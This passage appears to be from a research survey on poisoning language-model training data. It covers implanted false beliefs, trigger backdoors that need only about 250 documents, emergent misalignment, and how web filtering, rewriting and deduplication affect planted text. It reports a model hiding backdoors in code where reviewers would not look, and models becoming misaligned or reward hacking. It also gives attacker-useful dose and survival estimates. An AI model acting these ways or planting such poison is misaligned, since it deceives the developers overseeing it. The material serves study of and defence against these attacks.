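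In a honeypot test, the documents said that human reviewers always skip code that follows a certain kind of comment. A model instructed to hide backdoors in code then sometimes wrote such comments, although it almost always recognized the claim as false when asked to weigh it against the truth. A developer who looks for planted claims by asking the model to judge them could therefore miss one that still affects its behavior. But stating the claim in the prompt also led the model to write the comments, so the effect didn't require finetuning.

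### Testing how deeply a model believes a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this more thoroughly. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama 3.3 chat model with 70 billion weights. The claims fell into four categories of plausibility:

| Category | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
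| Events before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each corpus contained 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in total. Generating a corpus cost about $80 with the model the researchers used for most experiments and $16 with a cheaper one. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

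Direct tests consisted of open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the claim itself, and comparisons between full descriptions of its true and false versions. In indirect tests, the model did a task that depended on the claim. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear out at a different rate.

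After training on varied documents, the model usually answered in line with the false claim in both kinds of test. Egregious claims were the main exception. For most claims, it kept its answers even when a prompt warned that it had just been finetuned on something false, or when another model argued with it over four turns. Persuasive prompts could also make an ordinary model use a claim in indirect tests, but that model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Extra reasoning, tested up to 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

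### 40,000 paraphrases or 40,000 varied documents

Slocum and colleagues tested how much variety contributed by keeping the corpus at 40,000 texts and generating it from 1, 10, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 distinct prompts. With one prompt, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context. With 20,000 prompts, each prompt produced only about two texts.

Greater variety had little effect on the direct tests but greatly improved performance on the indirect ones. In the baking example, a model trained on paraphrases would do about as well as one trained on more varied documents when asked for the right oven temperature, but would be less likely to use that temperature when writing oven software or estimating a maintenance budget.

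The paraphrases in this experiment restated a passage of several paragraphs that included background and consequences, whereas those in the chatbot experiments mostly restated a short description. The result therefore doesn't show that 40,000 rewordings of a single sentence would be enough for a model to answer direct questions.

Slocum and colleagues think varied documents work better because they force the model to integrate the claim with what it already knows. Varied documents may also work better because they cover more consequences of the claim. For example, a bakery safety manual in the corpus might state the exact rule needed to answer a test question. Yang and colleagues' relation texts helped partly because they stated connections that a model would otherwise have to infer, and the diversity test can't separate that benefit from deeper integration. If coverage is the main reason,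 a planted claim would mostly affect tasks that resemble its documents.

The form of a text also seems to matter. Slocum and colleagues compared documents against an equal number of tokens of plain explanatory passages that stated the claim directly. The documents worked better, even though the passages had no fictional setting to distract from the claim.

*Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion after testing three models on invented facts from seven domains. The six tasks ranged from direct recall to simulated scenarios. Rewrites that changed little beyond the wording led to what the paper calls spurious memorization, in which a model learns which words occur together but can't reason with the fact. Using 12 rewriting strategies closed much of this gap. The models needed enough exposure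 to a fact, but beyond that point variety mattered more than quantity. The most effective texts contrasted the new fact with alternatives and connected it to things the model had already learned.

According to *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), rephrasing and Active Reading produce texts in many styles but often on very similar topics, while texts about relations between entities cover more topics in similar styles. The paper suggests that this is why adding more synthetic text brings diminishing returns, which would help explain the rephrasing plateau found in 2024. Its solution is to write each document to help answer a particular question. In the paper's experiments, accuracy then rose by about the same amount each time the volume of synthetic text doubled.

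### How many documents, and how often to repeat them

Slocum and colleagues tested six claims using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. The model typically began to favor the false version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, its answers matched the more plausible claims on most open-ended and multiple-choice questions. More documents still helped with egregious claims and with the harder test that set the true and false descriptions side by side.

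A smaller corpus usually means fewer training steps as well as fewer documents. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the smaller corpora until every model had trained for the same number of steps. A model with 2,000 documents trained on each one about 20 times, while a model with 40,000 trained on each one once. For the more plausible claims, the two did about equally well. This suggests that a single pass over 2,000 documents falls short mainly because it gives the model too few exposures, and that adding exposures does not always require new documents.

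Repeating documents was a poorer substitute for varied ones when the claim was implausible. On open-ended questions, belief in the claim that reviewers skip certain code fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. The model may need more varied documents to adopt a claim that conflicts with much of what it has learned, but two egregious claims are too few to establish this.

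The repetition test also used only direct questions, and performance on these had depended little on variety in the diversity test. It therefore doesn't show whether 2,000 repeated documents would support indirect reasoning as well as 40,000 different ones. Even the smallest corpus in the repetition test was far more varied than the 300 identical descriptions in the chatbot experiments.

The number of passes needed also depends on how much of the model the training can change. The main experiments used LoRA. When Slocum and colleagues reduced LoRA's trainable weights to the minimum, one pass over 40,000 documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored most of the effect.

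None of these numbers directly estimates what an attacker would need in pretraining, because about half the texts in this finetuning data supported the claim.

### Consistency, directness and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders instead of names. They then had a model fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly each produced substantial gains, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

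A correction by Wang and colleagues fits this finding. They originally reported that revising the documents substantially increased belief. In June 2025 they found a bug that had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, revision had a more modest benefit.

A document's apparent authority mattered little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the corpus to attribute its claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and found no strong differences. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

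This seems to conflict with Berglund and colleagues' experiment on invented news outlets, but those outlets contradicted each other, and other training data supported one of them. Here, all the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so training put less pressure on the model to distinguish between sources. If a planted claim has to compete with accurate pages, its effect could still depend on where it appears.

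A claim's plausibility strongly affected how much the model believed it after training. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility before finetuning, using the probability that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, the plots for the five tests show correlations of 0.39 to 0.64 between this probability and later belief, although the caption describes similar values as squared correlations. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted belief much less well on most tests.

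Plausible claims were also harder to detect inside the model. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. In a poisoning attack, a small lie about a recent or obscure event would therefore be easier to plant and harder to find than a claim that contradicts basic science.

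Slocum and colleagues also tested synthetic chats in place of documents. In each chat, an assistant asserts the false claim in reply to a user. The chats worked about as well as documents when the loss covered both sides of the conversation. They were less effective when it covered only the assistant's words, which is how developers usually train on chats. Because the chats both state the claim and show an assistant asserting it, similar scores don't mean that chats and documents are equally good at teaching a behavior.

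### Traces of a narrow corpus

Training a model on documents about one subject changes its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, even on text about other subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. They compared each model's activations with those of the same model before this finetuning, using the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences at each position.

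They used two existing techniques to interpret the averages. One converts them into related words, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false baking advice. The other adds an average difference to the model's activations while it writes, which makes the output resemble the finetuning data. A GPT-5 agent given these results and up to five prompts per model identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

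Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Because every document concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its loss by always favoring that subject in its predictions. When they canceled out the difference, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text. Varying the type of document doesn't prevent this, because a recipe, a news story and a safety manual about the same baking claim still share a subject.

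Adding unrelated text does weaken the traces. The researchers mixed different amounts of web text into 40,000 synthetic documents. One web text for every ten documents made a large difference, and the agents could no longer reliably name the subject when the amounts were equal. At the one-to-ten ratio, the traces in a Llama model with 1 billion weights fell to the background level, but the model also lost much of its belief in the false claims. Two other small models lost much less of their belief.

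This method could help a developer check finetuning data from an outside contractor, since a poison might make up much of a small dataset. The developer would need a copy of the model from before finetuning. The results on mixing suggest that the method would work much less well for a poison scattered through a pretraining corpus, although Minder and colleagues did not test that case.

### Corpora in use by late 2026

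Researchers still generate far more text than the 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which effects first appeared. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes varied document types, broad coverage and consistent content as common practice. Researchers usually build the largest corpora to teach a model a whole situation or pattern of behavior, which takes more than a single fact.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens. The documents describe a fictional family of AI models that add a particular symbol to their answers whenever they think someone is testing them. The researchers extracted 11 key facts, then generated 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The final corpus has about five documents per idea.

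After finetuning on this corpus, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights could add the symbol when it judged that a prompt was a test. As in the chatbot experiments, descriptions had led to a conditional behavior, but this model was newer and the corpus had hundreds of times as many texts. The model also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues used demonstrations to suppress that reasoning and reinforce the behavior, so the final model's success rates don't measure the effect of the documents alone.

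Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 10,000 documents per claim when they implanted claims separately. They also tried to train one model to believe any claim that appeared between special markers in its prompt, using about 10,000 different false claims with 200 to 500 documents each.

Each test prompt contained a claim the model had never trained on and a simple question about it. The original Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights treated the claim as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Training on varied claims taught the model a general way of treating them, much as biographies of celebrities had helped models use facts about other people. Because the prompt supplied the claim, the result doesn't mean that 200 documents are enough to plant one.

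Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting a single claim in the usual way made the model much worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. A developer could test for this change without knowing which claim to look for, but planted documents that make up only a small share of a large corpus may not cause it.

### When the claim has to change behavior

Some of the largest corpora have still failed to change behavior as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to describe a world where people regard reward hacking by AI systems as helpful. The documents contained some 200 million tokens, ten times as many as the corpora of Slocum and colleagues. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work, and learning to do it can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. The documents were meant to prevent that wider misbehavior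 by changing what reward hacking implied, but they did not.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar limit. The researchers finetuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models then expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but not when given loosely related questions or practical tasks. In a separate experiment, finetuning on conversations that expressed political views did affect how models handled a practical task.

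Slocum and colleagues had more success, possibly because their tasks needed a specific fact. A program for an oven has to set a temperature, and a model that has learned the wrong one is likely to use it. Information about factory farming doesn't determine how a model should carry out a task, because that also depends on how much weight the model gives the information.

Xu, Ji and colleagues, in *Memorizing is Not Enough*, distinguish four levels of learning new knowledge: memorization, retrieval, reasoning and association. A corpus varied enough for one level may not be varied enough for the next. Paraphrases of a detailed passage worked about as well as varied documents when questions addressed the claim directly, but indirect reasoning required documents that put the claim in many settings. An attacker may therefore need little variety beyond rewording to make a model repeat a falsehood,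 but would need much more for the falsehood to influence other decisions. Even then, the attack could fail if those decisions also depend on the model's values.

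## 2025: how many demonstrations a poison needs, and how varied they must be

Studies of poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so this assumption soon becomes unrealistic. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to control 260 million. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that an attacker needs far less poisoned text to teach a model a simple behavior by demonstration, and that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus.

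### 250 documents

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. Each training corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. In each poisoned document, ordinary text was followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

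The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share for the largest model was about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% usually assumed. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which should have diluted the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution.

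In the largest run, the poisoned documents were only about 1 billion tokens apart. Under the forgetting law that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2024, that is close enough for each to build on the one before. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, and under the same law the gain from each would be almost gone before the next. The law comes from experiments on facts in a different model, so this is a rough guide, but it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough in the largest corpora.

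### The same pattern in other settings

Souly and colleagues also resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Examples were less effective when many fell in the same batch. The researchers suggest the reason is that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, and examples in the same batch share one update.

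They found the same pattern in finetuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

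Training settings made a bigger difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, to one sixteenth of its earlier value.

Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoors more than mixing clean data in with it. Further finetuning on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated the Llama backdoor. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, those examples directly opposed the planted behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely.

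### Why so few documents can be enough

The gibberish backdoor trains the model to make a single fixed association, producing random tokens after the trigger. The test closely resembles the training text, and almost any jumble of tokens counts as success. The model doesn't have to retrieve a fact and apply it, as it would if it were acting on a description.

Each document also trained the behavior many times, because the model had to predict every one of its 400 to 900 gibberish tokens. Across the 250 documents, the model made roughly 160,000 predictions that trained the planted behavior.

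The documents also had different openings and different gibberish, so only the trigger reliably signaled what would follow, much as only the name did in the shuffled biographies. The main experiment didn't include copies of a single document, so it doesn't show how much of this variety the backdoor needed.

More demanding behaviors can take more demonstrations. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 finetuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model misuse its software tools after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common only with about 1,000 or more.

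### When clean data strengthens a poison

Adding clean data can even make a poison work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular name, which served as the trigger. A fresh copy of the model finetuned on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the new model answered most ordinary questions in German if they contained the trigger, but none without it.

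They found the same effect with bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century, and with an image classifier:

| Poisoned examples | Behavior tested, with the trigger present | Poison alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 archaic bird names | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 mislabeled images of digits | Misreads other digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

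In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as continuing a list. The model can therefore attribute the behavior to the task and ignore the trigger. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't call for the behavior. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the behavior that the model learns:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

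Here, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behavior to the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the behavior to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, it gives 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment with lists.

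A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by finetuning a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the data is harmless. The effect also makes the earlier finetuning counts harder to interpret. For every harmful request with a trigger, Souly and colleagues also trained the Llama model on a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. These clean examples may have helped the backdoor form, but the count of poisoned examples doesn't include them.

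### Repeating demonstrations or varying them

For some skills, repeating a few demonstrations works better than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training runs on worked solutions, all with the same number of updates. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 39% on reasoning tests after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, but only 17% after one pass over 51,200. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a dataset that repeated 500 mathematics problems but varied their solutions, with 128 sampled for each problem, worked about as well as one with 16,000 problems and four solutions each.

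*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that extra passes over the training data did not reliably improve performance on ordinary tasks and often made models worse at following instructions in general. On one task, a Qwen3 model's instruction-following score fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight.

Varied prompts matter when the behavior has to appear under new instructions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on puzzles with fixed instructions learned to ignore the instructions, because only the puzzles changed. Varying the instructions during training greatly improved performance under new ones. Varied triggers can also help, up to a point. In *GREAT* (2025), adding distinct triggers at first helped a backdoor respond to similar unseen ones, but adding more weakened it. With less poisoned data, fewer triggers worked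 best.

### Demonstrations of a broad disposition

A broad disposition is a tendency, such as giving harmful advice, that appears across many kinds of request. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For the same number of training steps, models trained on fewer unique examples became less misaligned, so repetition was a poorer substitute for new examples here than in the reasoning experiments.

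Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared with 1,500 bad health answers (25%) or 4,500 bad coding answers (75%). Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of bad answers mattered. An internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a share at which the model's answers showed no misalignment. A developer could use such a feature as an early warning.

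More training spreads a trait mainly by teaching it more strongly in its original setting. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. As they varied dataset size, number of passes and other settings, the results for each pair of subjects stayed close to the line

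Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where each p is the share of answers that show the trait. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Flattery was almost as common on new subjects as on the training subject. For unsafe answers, the line was less reliable at predicting the behavior of a model that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

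The kind of variety also matters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects with four tasks and finetuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks on the same subject. Finetuning on harmful medical advice, for example, would tend to affect a model's financial advice more than its medical summaries. This suggests an attacker would gain more from varying the tasks than the subjects, although none of these runs mixed combinations.

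The same number of demonstrations on the same subject can have different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the format of the training prompts also matters, even when their content stays the same.

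Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it emerged after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. The OpenAI team behind the persona study largely reversed it with about 120 correct examples. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that this kind of rapid recovery mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length.

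Developers face a similar problem when they try to teach good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused to act unethically in situations much like those in the test. Misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% when the researchers used 85 million tokens of such data. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement. That model also did better on a broader assessment, although its training data looked less like the test.

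Anthropic researchers suggest that demonstrations often don't make the intended lesson clear. In the invented example, transcripts of Tern measuring furniture in centimeters could mean that Tern always uses metric units or that it does so only for furniture. More furniture transcripts wouldn't show which rule is right, but a recipe in grams or a description of the rule would help. This ambiguity matters little when a poison teaches a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, because each demonstration shows the whole behavior.

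### Why 250 demonstrations can't be compared with thousands of descriptions

Implanting a false belief took Slocum and colleagues roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 8 to 40 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. But their documents were less than a third as long, so they used only about 2 to 12 times as many tokens. The training also differed, since the descriptions of the false belief made up about half of a finetuning dataset, while the demonstrations of the backdoor were a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

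The two kinds of poison were also meant to do different things. A rare trigger has little competition from other text, but a false claim about baking has to overcome what the model has already learned about baking, and the model must then use the claim in new situations.

An attacker may not need thousands of documents to teach a fixed response by description either. In the 2023 chatbot experiments, 300 paraphrases per chatbot were enough for GPT-3 to give one chatbot's fixed reply every time, although the data also included demonstrations of other chatbots. The gap between 250 documents and several thousand may therefore depend more on what the attacker wants the model to do than on whether the poison describes or demonstrates it. Testing this requires planting the same behavior in the same corpus both ways, as Hu and colleagues did in 2026.

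## July 2026: what web filtering and rewriting do to planted statements

In the experiments so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. When an attacker posts poison on the open web, the dose is the text that reaches training. That text can differ from what the attacker wrote in amount and wording, because developers discard most of what they crawl and increasingly rewrite what they keep.

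### From a public comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted public comments would reach a training corpus. They used stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora, and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments in these pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

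Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three filters. The result is

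0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

This figure is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl. It may be too high, because Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections in the pages' code, which doesn't reveal every protection against automated posting. In another sample, at most 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account.

At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would need about 750 attempts to get one planted document into the corpus. Planting the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and planting the 2,000 to 10,000 that shifted a model's beliefs in finetuning would take 1.5 million to 7.5 million. The finetuning documents were also about ten times as long as the planted comments. If descriptions really need that much more text, filtering greatly increases the extra work of planting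 them.

Some text that people see on a page never reaches training. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves each page before the ads would load in a browser.

### Filters respond to form

Pages with planted comments passed filtering 5.5% of the time, not significantly less often than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly raise the pass rate. Whether a page passes probably depends more on the rest of the page than on the comment.

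Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed faulty text and code to AI crawlers. Human reviewers found false facts, broken logic or other defects in 70% of a sample of its prose. The researchers then ran the service's prose and some genuine text through their reproductions of three public filtering pipelines:

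| Text | Kept by DCLM | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The pipelines removed the faulty prose because it looked like technical documentation, not because of its errors. The dose of the same poison could therefore be 500 times larger in one developer's training data than in another's, so the 0.13% estimate, which comes from a single pipeline, may not apply to others.

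Zhang and colleagues also found that such text had reached a real training corpus. They searched part of the released FineWeb dataset for 36 archived pages of computer-generated nonsense that another tool had served to crawlers, and found one of them.

### Why developers rewrite web text

Developers often have a language model restate web documents before training on them. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call these rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two kinds of rewrite, one in clear, Wikipedia-style prose and the other in question-and-answer form. One rephrased dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026).

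Rewriting lets developers get more out of scarce, high-quality text without repeating it word for word. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares the two approaches. The researchers trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
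|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.94% |

The model saw each passage ten times in every case. Most of the gain came from switching to a single rephrasing, and going from one to ten added only 1.6 percentage points. This suggests clearer writing may have helped more than variety. In practice, Moonshot rephrased each of its large knowledge corpora at most twice.

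Roberts and colleagues ran a newer comparison in October 2026, giving models with up to 3 billion weights only 5 billion tokens of natural text. A model of the same size, trained on that text, rewrote it. At every model size, models trained on the best mixture of natural and rewritten text predicted general text better than models trained on repeats of the natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest computing budget to 71% at the largest. On question answering, however, repeating the natural text worked better until the budget exceeded the equivalent of six passes over it.

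### What survives a rewrite

Graf and colleagues tested what rewriting does to four kinds of poison. They planted each kind in more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini restate every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
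| The same claim | The claim, still in question-and-answer form | 34.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

The content of the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but a model trained on them without the trigger would not learn to connect the two. Rewriting is therefore a strong defense against poison that depends on an exact string.

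Rewriting could make a planted claim easier for a model to use. All the claims began as questions with answers. In 31% of documents, the rewriting model kept the claim but not the format, turning a demonstration of an answer into something closer to a description. If a developer rewrote each page ten times and each rewrite had a 65% chance of keeping the claim, an attacker who had written one version would gain six or seven more on average. Rewriting into questions and answers might help the attacker further, since models learn facts especially well in that form.

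This is an inference, because Graf and colleagues rewrote each page once and didn't train a model on the rewritten pages. Developers may also choose to rewrite encyclopedias and textbooks rather than pages with comment sections. A rewrite of a single page, like any paraphrase, adds few connections to other facts.

Quality checks on the rewrites may not remove false claims. Moonshot compares each rephrased passage with its source to make sure the meaning hasn't changed. This guards against errors the rewriting model introduces, but it also favors rewrites that preserve a false claim in the source.

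### Matching copies and rewordings

Developers also remove duplicates. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint, but changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. To catch near-duplicates, developers commonly use MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short sequences of words two documents share. If A and B are the sets of sequences in the two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

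J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in either. A typical threshold for removal is 0.7 or 0.8.

"Tern gives all measurements in metric units" and "All measurements from Tern are in metric units" state the same fact. The first contains five three-word sequences and the second six, but they share only "in metric units", so their similarity is 1/10, far below the threshold.

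Deduplication removes a lot of repeated text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), exact matching removed 66% of the documents in one web corpus, and MinHash removed 24% of those that remained. Exact matching would reduce a thousand identical pages to one. But in Graf and colleagues' simulation, deduplicating whole documents did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was on a different page.

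Deduplication also misses text that a program generates new each time. Zhang and colleagues found 179 archived captures from a tool that reuses its pages, but only 55 distinct documents among them. All 14 captures from Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request, were different.

Near-copies that escape deduplication still affect what a model memorizes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token passages in training data along with altered copies. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorization of the original as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it contributed 13% to 19% as much. Replacements that preserved the meaning worked only slightly better than those that didn't, so the models were mostly memorizing shared wording.

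More capable models may respond more to the meaning that texts share. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the weight changes that a text and its translation would each cause in a model. These changes were much more similar in stronger models than in weaker ones, where they were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English texts. If the same is true of paraphrases, differently worded statements of a planted claim could reinforce one another almost like exact copies and still be hard for MinHash to match.

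### Searching for shared meaning

Semantic deduplication compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of by their words. *DecomposeRL* (2026) adds this step when cleaning a dataset of factual claims because MinHash misses paraphrases. This is manageable when each entry is a single claim, but a web page contains many claims, and a planted sentence may barely affect the page's embedding.

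In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried semantic deduplication on a web corpus at the Chinese company Meituan. The method found groups of pages that MinHash had missed, such as hundreds of thousands of pages built from one template with different numbers filled in. But even at similarity scores of 0.99 or higher, 37.5% of pairs were false matches. Requiring evidence from several similar documents before deleting one lowered this to 28.0%. Specialist documents are especially likely to be wrongly removed because they share so much vocabulary.

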